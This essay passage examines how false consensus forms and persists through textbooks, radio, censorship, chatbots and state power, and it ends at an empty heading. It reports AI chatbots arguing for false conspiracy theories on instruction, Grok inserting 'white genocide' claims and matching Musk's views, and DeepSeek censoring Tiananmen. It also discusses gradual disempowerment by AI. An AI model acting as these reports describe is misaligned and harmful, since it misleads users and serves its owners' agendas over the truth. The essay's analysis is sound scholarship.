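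A 2013 survey of nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University found that students who had used the new textbooks trusted government officials more, considered China more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets and of unconstrained democracy. They did not trust banks, foreign investors or people in general any more than other students did, which suggests that the change came from the content of the books.

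The estimated size of the effect differs between versions of the research. A persuasion rate is the share of people who adopt a view after hearing a message, because of that message, among those who did not already hold it. Summarizing a 2014 draft on the economics site VoxEU, the researchers put the rate at around 20%. In the later paper, the median across all the questions was 8%, and more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%. Even 8% is high for political persuasion. Cantoni and colleagues cite estimates of 3% to 8% for the American television channel Fox News.

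The new textbooks did not change every belief the government wanted to change. Students' views of ethnic minorities and their sense of national identity did not change significantly. Their support for protecting the environment, if anything, fell slightly, perhaps because they thought it would slow economic growth. But the textbooks did influence a belief that many students could check. Students who had used the new books thought bribes were less necessary in everyday dealings, a subject on which many of their families must have had first-hand experience.

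Foreign media did not offer much protection either. Students who followed it had different political views from those who didn't, but the new textbook's effect on the two groups was not detectably different. This counts against the hope that people will correct what they learned at school as soon as they can read something else.

The Chinese evidence on durability covers a much shorter period than the German evidence. The students had left high school between one and four years earlier, and the effect was similar across the cohorts that had used the new books. This durability compares well with that found in the chatbot experiments, but it is weak evidence of what these people will believe at sixty. The study also compared the effects of two official textbooks, so it measured the effect of rewriting a lesson, which may be much smaller than the effect of twelve years of state schooling.

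Peking University students are unusual too. They learned their textbooks well enough to get into one of China's best universities, which might exaggerate the effect, but they also have a reputation for criticising the government, which might reduce it. Only about 19% of undergraduates answered the survey. The researchers later recruited 347 students who had not answered it, and the results were similar on governance and markets but quite different on whether ordinary people can judge their leaders.

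Attempts to shape children's loyalties can also provoke resistance. Research by Fouka, cited by Cantoni and colleagues, found that official efforts to assimilate German-Americans in the early twentieth century backfired. In 2012, tens of thousands of people protested in the streets when the authorities tried to bring a mainland Chinese curriculum into Hong Kong's schools. Parents sometimes notice what a school is teaching and object. But Alfons Heck, who rose to a high position in the Hitler Youth, wrote after the war that children like him never had a chance unless their parents resisted and passed on their opposition, and that few did.

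### From one generation to the next

A simple model shows how far schooling could take a belief if it had the same effect on every generation. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose that in each generation, schools convert 20% of those who would otherwise not have held the belief, while 10% of those who would have held it come to reject it. If b is the share of believers, then:

b(next) = b + 0.2(1 − b) − 0.1b

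The share starts at zero and rises to 20%, then 34%, then 44%. It levels off at two thirds, where conversions exactly replace losses. In general, it levels off at c/(c + l), where c is the conversion rate and l is the loss rate.

| Non-believers converted per generation | Believers lost per generation | Share of believers in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 10% | 83% |
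| 100% | 10% | 91% |
| 20% | 50% | 29% |
| 20% | 1% | 95% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 99% |

Better teaching alone cannot produce a near-total consensus in this model. Even if schools converted every non-believer, a loss rate of 10% would keep believers at 91% of the population. With a conversion rate of 20%, a 99% consensus would require a loss rate of only one believer in five hundred. A ruler who wanted a permanent false consensus would therefore gain more from preventing doubt than from improving the lessons.

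The German evidence suggests that the loss rate varies with circumstances. The share of committed anti-Semites more than halved between people born in the 1930s and those born in the 1940s. At a loss rate of 10% a generation, it would have taken about 165 years after the lessons stopped for the share to halve (taking a generation as 25 years). With the regime gone, children heard other things, and most never acquired the belief.

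The opposite could happen while a regime is still in power. People may be less likely to doubt a belief when they rarely meet anyone who rejects it. Suppose the loss rate is 30% multiplied by the share of non-believers. With a conversion rate of 20%, belief still levels off at two thirds, because the loss rate there is 0.3 × ⅓, or 10%. If schools then raise the conversion rate to 50%, belief passes 90% within four generations instead of levelling off at 83%, and it keeps rising towards 100% because fewer and fewer people are left to spread doubt.

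Nobody knows which version is closer to the truth, and the answer probably varies with the belief. When people can discover a mistake for themselves, as a farmer can with bad seed, some will always drop the belief, however many of their neighbours hold it. Mill's hope that people will keep rediscovering the truth depends on this. But when people can learn of a mistake only from each other, as with most mistakes about history, the belief could become universal and stay that way.

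### What an AI tutor would change

China's new textbooks took six years to reach the provinces, which first had to train teachers and prepare extra materials. But a company that runs an AI tutor could change its lessons for every pupil in a country overnight. The change would also be harder to notice and resist. Parents can read a textbook, and teachers who think it is false may object to it or quietly teach something else. If an AI tutor talks to each pupil separately, no adult will read more than a fraction of the conversations.

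A sudden change would also be harder to study. Cantoni and colleagues could measure the effect of China's textbooks only because the slow rollout gave students of nearly the same age different books. If every pupil's tutor changed on the same day, there would be no such comparison. But outsiders could ask the tutor thousands of questions, publish the answers, and test old versions against new ones, if the supplier let them. That would be easier than finding out what thousands of teachers say in their classrooms.

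Having one supplier for many schools is less new. Every Chinese province except Shanghai already used the same politics textbook. AI would make more difference where schools and teachers now choose their own materials, because a single popular AI tutor could replace many books with different mistakes. It could also make lessons more alike across countries. A pupil who suspects that a national textbook is wrong can often find a foreign one that disagrees, but this would be less useful if schools in both countries used the same model.

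A tutor can also give each pupil individual attention. Nazi lessons had the most effect where they matched local prejudice, but the Hitler Youth handbook made the same case to everyone. A tutor could find out what a pupil already believes, start from there, and answer doubts as soon as they arise. In the model, this might both raise the conversion rate and lower the loss rate. This is a guess based on the experiments with adults, since it would be unethical to test it by teaching children falsehoods. A tutor could also use the same attention to help a pupil who doubts something true, or to explain an objection that a textbook leaves out.

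Pupils might also come to depend on the tutor for their beliefs, which would be a form of belief offloading. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* counts a belief as offloaded when the system's output is a real cause of it, the person reasons from it or acts on it, and it persists and continues to guide them in line with the system's original output. The paper is a conceptual analysis and has no data on how often this happens. It notes that most users rely on a few models, so an update to one could shift many people's beliefs in the same direction.

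Children have always met something like these conditions with their teachers. Most ten-year-olds who believe that the Earth goes round the Sun have not checked this for themselves. This does no harm to error correction as long as some of those children grow up able to check what they were taught and know when they should. So the more serious worry about AI in schools may be that it deprives pupils of practice in checking.

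### Losing the habit of checking

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* reports randomised trials of what happens when people lose an AI assistant they have just been using. In the largest, American adults worked through a series of fraction problems, some with the chatbot GPT-5, which would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more problems. People who had used AI solved 71% of these problems, while those who had worked alone throughout solved 77%. In a similar trial on reading comprehension, the figures were 76% and 89%, and the people who had used AI also gave up more often.

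Most of the loss in the larger trial was among people who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so the ones who asked for answers may have been less interested to begin with. The same caution applies to *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles in which people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not.

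These losses were small and followed only ten or fifteen minutes of AI use. The participants in the fraction and reading trials were adults, and the researchers tested them immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. The paper also cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked on their own. A version designed to guide students instead of giving them answers did less harm.

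A society's ability to correct its mistakes depends more on whether people can judge doubtful claims than on whether they can solve problems with known answers, such as fractions. Several recent experiments have tested whether AI teaches people to judge such claims.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 67 people judged whether news items were real or fake in three sessions over four weeks. Discussing an item with a chatbot made them about 21 percentage points more accurate on it. But their accuracy on new items, which they judged alone at the end of each session, fell 15 points from the first session to the last, almost entirely because they missed more of the fakes.

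This is weak evidence that a skill was wasting away. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help from AI, had fallen by only about 7 points by the fourth week, which could easily be chance. People may have been tired, or relying on an assistant they had used a minute before. No comparison group did the same tasks without AI.

A larger experiment, with 961 people, had such a group. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) gave some people an AI system that summarised the evidence on a claim and delivered a verdict, and others one that guided them through the evidence without a verdict. A third group searched for themselves after reading advice on how to check claims, and a fourth read unrelated news. The two AI groups made the largest immediate gains in accuracy. Ten days later, on new claims, they did no better than the people who had read the news, while those who had searched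 for themselves still had a large advantage.

This is the best evidence that people learn to check claims by doing it themselves. But the researchers added the self-search group in a later phase instead of assigning people to all four groups at once, so its members may have differed from the others in other ways. Churina and colleagues also cite earlier research in which searching online made people more likely to believe false claims, so telling pupils to look things up does not guarantee that they will learn to do it well.

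*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that asks questions before giving its verdict, with people in the United States, India and Singapore. The chatbot showed them how to check real photographs with false captions by examining the picture, the source and the surrounding evidence. People became slightly better at telling true captions from false ones, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, but the improvement had disappeared a week later. There were signs that they ended up worse than people who had never used the chatbot, though the combined result from the three countries was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

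Together, these experiments show fairly clearly that a few conversations with AI do not teach people to check claims. They are much weaker evidence that such conversations damage an ability people already have. The participants were adults with decades of practice. A child who has always had an assistant might never acquire the ability, but it would take years to find out. Other teaching methods often fail too. Jaidka and colleagues cite an hour-long, in-person media-literacy course in India that produced no measurable improvement.

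### AI tutors in El Salvador

In December 2025, the company xAI (2025) announced that it would bring its chatbot, Grok, into more than 5,000 public schools in El Salvador as a tutor over the next two years, reaching over a million students. It called this the world's first nationwide AI education programme. NDTV reported that the company and the government would develop the system together, and also mentioned allegations that Grok had denied the Holocaust. In the conspiracy experiments, Grok 4 had readily argued for false theories when told to, so what it taught students would depend greatly on who wrote its instructions.

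What followed was smaller, and its connection with Grok is unclear. In August 2026, President Nayib Bukele replied to a post by Elon Musk, the head of xAI, about using Grok in Salvadoran education, and promised "fantastic news" (Martínez, 2026, *Bukele anticipa "noticias fantásticas" sobre Grok en escuelas*). In September, Bukele said that 171 pilot schools with AI tutors had matched Germany and Sweden on PISA, the international school tests (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*). After criticism, he explained that the scores came from the pilot and were not the national average (Carranza, 2026, *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa*).

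Even if the scores are right, they don't isolate the effect of AI. The pilot also trained teachers and introduced new teaching methods, according to Graterol's *Bukele apuesta por la inteligencia artificial para "transformar la educación pública"*. By October, the government was bringing AI tutors to 1,000 schools and aiming to reach about 500,000 students, with World Bank support, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). That programme began in ten schools in 2024, more than a year before the xAI announcement, so its results should not be taken as results for Grok.

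Test scores would not reveal a false consensus. Pupils with an excellent tutor could do very well in mathematics and reading while all learning the same mistaken account of their country's history. Researchers would have to ask pupils what they believe about disputed subjects, and ask them again as adults. Because El Salvador is expanding its use of AI tutors gradually, researchers could for a while compare pupils of the same age with and without them. This comparison will no longer be possible if the tutors reach every school.

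## News, search and censorship

Someone who learned a false belief at school may find a better account as an adult, in the news or through a search. A false consensus can survive this only if the better account is unavailable or hardly anyone reads it. Researchers have studied both situations in countries where the government tried to control the news. Their results are useful now that people ask chatbots for facts.

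### Who controlled German radio

German radio avoided politics until 1929, when the democratic Weimar government introduced political news that favoured its own side, and it gave the Nazis almost no airtime. After Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, the Nazis took control of the stations and used them to support their own party. Hitler, who had never had access to the radio before, spoke on it 16 times in the five weeks before the March election.

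*Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) uses the position and power of transmitters to calculate how well people in each of 958 districts could receive radio broadcasts. It then compares changes in the Nazi vote between districts with good and poor reception. It estimates that radio reduced the Nazi vote share by about 4 percentage points in September 1930, when the party won 18.2% of the vote, and increased it by about 3 points in March 1933, when the party won 43.9%.

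The gain from radio in 1933 was about a quarter of the party's total gain since the election four months earlier. That is a lot for five weeks of broadcasts, especially as the campaign was aimed mainly at poor workers, who seldom owned a radio. But by the same estimate, 41% of voters would have chosen the Nazis without help from radio.

Radio also influenced Germans after the Nazis had secured their dictatorship. Where reception was good, people sent more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper, and the authorities deported more Jews, mostly because ordinary Germans had denounced them. These effects were strongest in places with a long history of antisemitism. In places without one, Adena and colleagues found that the broadcasts backfired, perhaps because they showed listeners what kind of regime they had.

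Nazi schooling followed the same pattern. But the number of radios in a town had no detectable effect on antisemitism fifty years later, so radio may have changed people's short-term behavior more than their lasting beliefs.

### People who could look but didn't

Most East Germans could watch West German television, which carried political news their government would have preferred them not to see. Scholars and politicians have often assumed that it helped bring down the communist regime. Kern and Hainmueller (2009), in *Opium for the Masses*, tested this using the district of Dresden, which hills and distance largely cut off from the signal. They used a formerly secret survey of 3,564 mostly young East Germans, taken less than a year before the Berlin Wall fell. Only about 30% of those in the Dresden district ever watched West German television, compared with 97% elsewhere.

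Watching it made people more supportive of the regime, by 11% to 15% on average, and happier with how they could spend their free time. This suggests that although people could see a richer and freer country every evening, they mostly watched for the entertainment, which made life under communism easier to bear.

The result depends on Dresden having been otherwise similar to the other districts. Kern and Hainmueller show that living conditions and voting in 1946 were similar, but one district is weak evidence for a general rule. The regime also collapsed soon afterwards, despite any help it got from Western entertainment. Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern found no evidence that West German television was important in mobilising the protests of 1989, so foreign news does not seem to be what brought people onto the streets.

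China blocks foreign news sites, but people can get around the block with cheap software. In an experiment for *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities and gave a randomly chosen group free use of the software for 18 months. Only 55% activated it, while 86% of the students who won a free video-streaming account at the same time activated the account. Of the students who actively used the software, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news sites.

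Fear does not seem to explain why few students went looking for censored news. Most of the students who used the tool visited pornographic sites with it, even though they knew the service kept a record. And when the researchers asked students directly whether they completely trusted the central government, about 69% said no.

For the first four months, Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news. Newsletters about blocked websites had little effect, but a series of four quizzes worked. Each quiz paid $2.50 for an answer that students could find on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Students who had activated the tool began to spend more than five minutes a week on the site, and many kept reading after the payments stopped. At the end of the experiment, about 23% of the students who had received both the tool and the encouragement paid to keep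 their access. Chen and Yang conclude that the students had underestimated how much they would value uncensored news.

Reading foreign news changed the students' views. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, students newly exposed to it reported 21% less trust in the government and were more pessimistic about the economy. These differences remained a year after the payments ended. Most of the effect of a single conversation with a chatbot does not last that long, but the students had also kept reading. The news did not spread far. When one student learned about a censored event, a roommate became only about 13 percentage points more likely to know about it.

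Censorship can therefore depend on a lack of supply or on a lack of demand. One smuggled newspaper may badly damage the official account if people want dissenting news and can't get it, but a government can tolerate many leaks if people don't want it. In simulations based on their results, Chen and Yang found that China's censorship could survive even if far more students had free access to foreign sites. It would be at risk if every student also got the encouragement, because enough of them would start reading to inform the rest.

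A lack of demand is thus an easy way to protect a false consensus but not a very reliable one, since a few small payments were enough to raise demand. Obvious censorship can also make people curious. When some of the students realised in April 2016 that China had blocked *The Economist*, they spent significantly more time reading it.

### Asking a chatbot instead

AI can greatly increase the supply of dissenting accounts. A chatbot can find a foreign report, translate it and explain the background in seconds. It may do less to increase demand for them. The Beijing students did not know what they were missing, and a chatbot mostly answers the questions people ask, whereas a newspaper's front page shows readers stories they would never have thought to ask about. A chatbot could bring up such stories too, if its maker wanted it to.

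A government-controlled chatbot might reduce demand further. Someone who had heard a rumour could ask about it and get a fluent, friendly answer that was false, with no blocked page to make them suspicious.

So far, few people rely on chatbots for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use them for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call them their main source. The figures come from a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, according to the University of Oxford. By comparison, The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026) reports that 54% get news from social media and video networks, 52% from television, and 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps. In Britain and the United States, chatbot use for news is not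 rising, according to Press Gazette (2026).

People who use chatbots for news tend to be those who follow it most closely. They can compare a chatbot's answer with other sources, so they are unlikely to accept a false consensus. This may not hold for younger people. In the youngest age group, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest.

But these figures understate how much people rely on AI for facts. Someone who asks a chatbot what caused a war, or whether two medicines are safe together, probably doesn't think of the answer as news. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which 42% of American adults used chatbots to search for information.

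In October 2026, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that chatbots could become a "truth oracle" within a decade, the default place to settle factual questions. He expects common errors to become rarer as companies connect language models to tools that search the web, retrieve documents and analyse data (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Arvind Narayanan says chatbots could become a 'truth oracle'*). Wikipedia went through a similar change, from a reference work that people distrusted to one that many consider authoritative. Narayanan called the shift to chatbots neither inevitable nor necessarily desirable.

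Fewer errors would be good for nearly everyone, but the remaining errors might be harder to catch, because people seldom check a source that is almost always right. Suppose users check one answer in ten while a chatbot is often wrong, but only one in a thousand once it becomes very reliable. Each person who receives a wrong answer is a hundred times less likely to check it. But if a million people receive the same wrong answer, a thousand of them will still check, which should be enough to catch the error as long as they have an independent source to check it against.

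### Who finds things out in the first place

For recent events, the independent check is usually a reporter who investigated them. Wihbey (2024), in *AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy*, points out that AI systems learn from records of the past, while democracies often depend on things that people know or want but have not yet told anyone. A model that can search the web can find a newer report only if someone has written one. If a factory is poisoning a river and no reporter has talked to the people who live nearby, a chatbot will find no news report about it.

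Some fear that chatbots will take away the income that pays for journalism. In a speech reposted in Brodner's *The Speech We Have Needed*, the speaker accuses technology companies of taking news organisations' work without payment, along with the audiences and revenue it would have earned. The speaker expects this to leave "fewer and fewer journalists" doing original reporting. Narayanan says the "real crisis" is the unequal bargaining power between publishers and AI companies. Publishers depend on chatbots for distribution more than an AI company depends on any one publisher, so AI companies can pay less than the journalism is worth. Narayanan suggests that a tax on AI and social media companies could help.

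In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries and territories, a little under half of the people who used chatbots for news said they always or often click through to the original source. They make up only 4% of everyone surveyed, compared with 19% who said the same of search engines, but only 9% of respondents used chatbots for news at all. People may exaggerate how often they click through, but the figures do not show that chatbot users ignore the original reporting. Those who click through from a chatbot are also more likely than those who click through from a search engine to say they want to verify the news.

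Newspapers were declining well before chatbots, and Narayanan expects AI to speed this up. Some of the lost work has moved to specialist publications, charities and independent journalists. The number of stories is a poor guide to how much reporting is left, because AI can produce stories without any reporting. *Slopaganda* (Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, 2025) cites a *Guardian* report that News Corp Australia was publishing 3,000 AI-generated "local" stories a week.

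A shortage of reporters mostly affects the first stage of error correction, noticing the mistake. The danger is greater for facts that only a reporter is likely to look for, such as what a local government has done with its money, than for facts about a famous war or a common disease. Thousands of scholars and doctors also study those subjects, so a shortage of reporters would not create a false consensus about them.

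### Who decides what the chatbot says

A government can control a chatbot's answers directly by law. Since August 2023, China has required chatbots offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values". When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular chatbot in January 2025, users soon found that it would not discuss the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, which American chatbots describe.

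Owners can also influence answers, sometimes without meaning to. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Two months later, users noticed that a new version sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. xAI said that when users asked the model for its own opinion, it had looked for the company's or Musk's views to match them. The company then changed the model's instructions.

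These incidents show that such influence is possible, but not how common it is. Users noticed them quickly, partly because the chatbots behaved so oddly. A refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square shows the user that there is something to find out, much as the block on *The Economist* did. A smooth answer that left out the killings would be more effective censorship, and users would take longer to notice it.

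A government might influence foreign chatbots it can't regulate. Models learn from the text available in each language, so if a government closes independent newspapers and fills the web with its own account, a model may learn mostly that account. As noted earlier, answers in English tend to match the English Wikipedia, so people who can ask in English may have some protection, but those who ask in the local language may not.

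Rival chatbots sometimes behave differently. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote false theories that models from three other companies readily argued for. Anyone who can ask an American chatbot can also easily discover DeepSeek's silence about Tiananmen Square. People who doubt one chatbot's answer can get an independent check by asking another, but the behavior of the Beijing students suggests that many people won't do this without a reason.

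About a third of people who use chatbots for news have asked one to judge how reliable a source is. The Reuters Institute found that this use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press has little freedom. A foreign chatbot could be very useful there, as long as the government lets people use it and its training data doesn't draw too heavily on the same controlled press.

### Could AI make public opinion more accurate?

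Some writers expect AI to improve what people believe about politics. The philosopher Dan Williams argues that language models are moving public opinion away from populist stories and back towards expert consensus, according to the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya. He builds on the journalist Dylan Matthews's argument that language models are "epistemically converging", meaning that they bring people's views of reality closer together, whereas social media drove them apart. Hvylya reports that Williams also compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago. Lippmann thought the modern world was too big for citizens to understand from experience, and wanted the bureaus to collect and explain the facts.

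Kotran makes a similar case based on the companies' incentives. Social media companies profit from holding people's attention, while AI companies' most important customers are businesses such as law firms and banks, which need accurate answers. People who ask a chatbot instead of scrolling through a feed should get better information and see less from the political extremes. Kotran says a simulation by John Burn-Murdoch, published in the *Financial Times* in March 2026, first inspired the idea. A simulation can show which way opinions would move under its assumptions, but not whether real people's opinions have moved.

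The argument from incentives is strongest for facts that customers can check. A bank that loses money because of a wrong figure will complain, and a doctor may notice bad advice about medicines. But few customers lose anything when a chatbot gives a misleading account of their country's past. Still, chatbots have reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which supports the view that AI can make people's beliefs more accurate when its makers want it to.

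The 2026 midterm elections in the United States gave some support to the optimists, or at least did not confirm the worst fears about fake videos and images. Campaigns spent at least $137 million on AI-generated advertisements, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Kotran. But a field report from Harvard's Ash Center, which Kotran also quotes, said that as of late October there were "no standout stories of deepfakes significantly misleading a particular segment of voters". (A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI.)

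The spending figure doesn't measure deception, since an advertisement can use AI and still be honest. The Ash Center's finding makes a large, obvious deception unlikely, but it can't rule out many small ones or one late in the campaign. An election is also a poor test of what chatbots tell people in private, because opponents and journalists can't expose those answers as easily as a public deepfake.

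Fakes also spread outside the campaigns. In July 2026, a fake photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell on life support went viral. *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) describes how detection tools eventually identified it by an invisible watermark that some AI generators add. A few days later, McConnell's office released a real photograph to end the speculation. People corrected this falsehood, but as fakes become common, a real photograph may no longer settle such a question for people who have learned to distrust pictures. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) warns that what we see online is becoming harder to verify as synthetic content becomes cheaper and more convincing.

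### Moderate beliefs can still be false

Even if AI makes public opinion more moderate, it may not make it more accurate. Suppose a country is divided over how many civilians died in a war. Half the population believes the correct number, 80,000, and the other half believes 20,000. The table shows what happens if everyone asks the same chatbot and accepts its answer.

| What the chatbot tells everyone | Difference between the camps | Average error | Who has the right figure |
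|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (people keep their views) | 60,000 | 30,000 | Half the population |
| 50,000, halfway between the camps | 0 | 30,000 | Nobody |
| 80,000, the experts' figure, when they are right | 0 | 0 | Everyone |
| 20,000, the experts' figure, when they are wrong | 0 | 60,000 | Nobody |

Moving everyone to the middle ends the argument without reducing the average error. Nobody is left who believes the true figure and could explain it to the others, so everyone now accepts an error that half the country would have disputed.

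Williams's claim is about expert consensus. Experts are usually closer to the truth than the middle of public opinion, so AI that repeats their views should make beliefs more accurate on most questions. But when the experts are wrong, as Liebig and the doctors who endorsed the meat extract were, the correction has to come from someone who disagrees with them. Williams, as quoted by Hvylya, says social media helped populism by exposing voters to "widespread non-elite perspectives". Many of those perspectives were false or hateful, but a system that sends everyone back to the experts could also make it harder for a critic who is right to find an audience.

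American television in the 1960s shows how this can happen without AI. On a typical evening, about 90% of viewers watched the news on one of three networks. All three wanted the largest possible audience and relied heavily on official sources. Their coverage was moderate, and Americans broadly agreed on basic facts. In August 1964, the government announced that North Vietnamese boats had attacked American destroyers for the second time in three days. The second attack almost certainly never happened, but the press largely repeated the official account, and Congress authorised military action with only two senators opposed.

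A chatbot that accurately summarised the most respected sources that week would have repeated the mistake. Americans learned more only over the following years, through a Senate investigation and a secret Pentagon history of the war that a former official leaked to *The New York Times*.

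## Science, courts and elections

Americans learned the truth about the Gulf of Tonkin partly because some people in authority did not answer to the president. A Senate committee could question officials and ask for their records. When the government tried to stop *The New York Times* from publishing the leaked Pentagon Papers in 1971, the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper. The senators and judges could check the president without being wiser than he was, because he could not dismiss them.

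Soviet biologists had no such protection in 1948, when their government made a false theory of heredity official. The government supported the theory for sixteen years, although most of the country's geneticists had known from the start that it was wrong.

### How a false biology became official

In the 1920s, Soviet genetics was among the best in the world. Its leading figure, Nikolai Vavilov, collected seeds in about fifty countries, hoping to end hunger by breeding better crops. Then Stalin forced the peasants onto collective farms, food ran short, and the government wanted immediate remedies.

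Trofim Lysenko, a young agronomist from a Ukrainian peasant family, chilled the seeds of winter wheat so that farmers could sow them in spring, a technique called vernalization. Chilling does make such plants develop sooner, but Lysenko also claimed that it would greatly increase yields and that the plants would pass the change on to their offspring. Geneticists already knew that the claim about inheritance was false. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky recount in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics* (2019) that experts called the technique promising in 1929 but advised thorough testing first. The government ordered farms to adopt it in 1931 anyway. By 1935 vernalization had proved very laborious and sometimes harmful, because fewer of the treated seeds germinated.

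Lysenko blamed the failure on enemies, an explanation that appealed to Stalin, and made new promises. Geneticists said they needed four or five years to breed a new variety, and Lysenko said he could do it in two or three. During the purges of 1936 to 1938, the authorities shot 12 of the 52 members of the Soviet agricultural academy, and Lysenko became its president. In 1939 he and an ally denounced Vavilov to the prime minister. The police arrested Vavilov the next year, and he starved to death in prison in 1943.

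Even then, biologists kept teaching genetics and criticising Lysenko. After the war they sent the Communist Party's Central Committee many complaints about him. Lysenko appealed to Stalin, who had given him some seeds of a branching wheat. Lysenko promised that it would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 or 800. Stalin replied that the theory Lysenko promoted was the only scientific one, and personally reviewed the speech Lysenko was to give at a meeting of the academy.

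About 700 people attended that meeting in August 1948, and 8 of the 56 speakers defended genetics. In his closing statement, Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had approved his report, which meant nobody could safely disagree with it. Three of the eight recanted immediately. The geneticist Joseph Rapoport never did, and it took him ten years to get back into science. That autumn, universities dismissed 127 teachers, 66 of them professors, and several thousand people eventually lost their jobs or their rank. Officials also had textbooks and laboratory strains destroyed.

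### What kept genetics alive

Soviet biologists had noticed that Lysenko's theory was false, and until 1948 they could still tell other people. Error correction failed first at the stage of action, because the only people who could withdraw support from Lysenko did not want to. The government then stopped biologists from openly disputing the theory or teaching otherwise, so students who started after 1948 learned it from the official textbooks.

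Genetics survived mainly where the state needed results. Leading plant breeders kept using Vavilov's methods but credited Lysenko. Pavel Luk'ianenko, who had used genetics to breed a high-yield, disease-resistant wheat, told the 1948 meeting that he had followed the official theory. Vavilov's brother Sergei, a physicist who headed the Academy of Sciences, praised Lysenko in public but called the affair "sad and shameful" in his diary. In return for his public support, the authorities let him handle the purge of his own academy, which lost fewer people than the universities did.

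Physicists were safer than biologists. The Party had planned a session to condemn quantum physics and relativity, but dropped it because nuclear research was important to the military. After Stalin died in 1953 and his successor, Nikita Khrushchev, relaxed censorship, some physicists used their position to help the biologists. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including three future Nobel laureates and the heads of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's domination. The government removed Lysenko as president of the agricultural academy, and over the next two years new genetics laboratories opened inside physics institutes.

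Geneticists abroad had meanwhile continued their research. One of them, the Russian-born Theodosius Dobzhansky, translated Lysenko's book into English so that colleagues could judge it. The discovery of the structure of DNA in 1953 made the denial of genes look absurd even to non-biologists.

But Khrushchev believed Lysenko's promises too, and kept him as an adviser. Official support ended only in October 1964, when the Central Committee removed Khrushchev from power. Soviet voters had no way to remove him sooner. Lysenko's followers went on running the agricultural academy for years, and an unofficial ban on criticising Lysenko lasted until the mid-1980s. In 2014, a Russian Ministry of Culture programme supported a book that portrayed him as a great scientist.

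A government with advanced AI might have been able to do without some of the people who saved genetics. If AI systems had designed its bombs, it would have had less reason to listen to the physicists. But it would still have needed to grow wheat, and an AI system can't breed better wheat with a false theory of heredity. The correct theory would have stayed in use somewhere, even if no school taught it, so a false consensus about heredity would be hard to make permanent.

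### States that need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that AI could change what governments need. In the paper's view, states serve people's interests largely because they need workers to tax, officials to run things, and soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. Many governments built schools and extended the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers.

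AI could weaken this dependence without a coup or a malicious machine. Each step would look reasonable, since AI officials are cheaper and faster than human ones, and a country that refused to use them might fall behind its rivals. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to draft and explain laws. AI surveillance could let the police stop protests before they started. People might then know that a policy was a mistake but have no way to make anyone correct it.

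The best evidence for this comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. Governments that get most of their money from natural resources tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was a democracy long before it found oil, or because it still taxes its people heavily. The rest of the argument is a projection, because every existing state, however repressive, still relies on human soldiers and officials.

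The Lysenko affair also suggests that being needed protects people less than Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies. Stalin needed farmers and plant breeders, but about six million people died in the famine of 1932–33, and he had the breeders' leaders shot. The physicists were safer because he would soon have noticed if the bomb programme stopped.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out opposition. He points out that every feedback in Kulveit and colleagues' account makes matters worse, which in effect assumes that people would lose their influence without organising, striking or voting for someone who promised to stop it. People have often resisted new technologies, and Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause upheaval before the technology itself does.

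Kulveit and colleagues partly answer Jedlička's objection by arguing that the same changes weaken the means of resistance. A strike achieves little if nobody needs the workers. The outcome therefore depends on timing. Jedlička's objection is strong as long as people have jobs that matter and police who might side with them, as is the case today.

### More than officials can read

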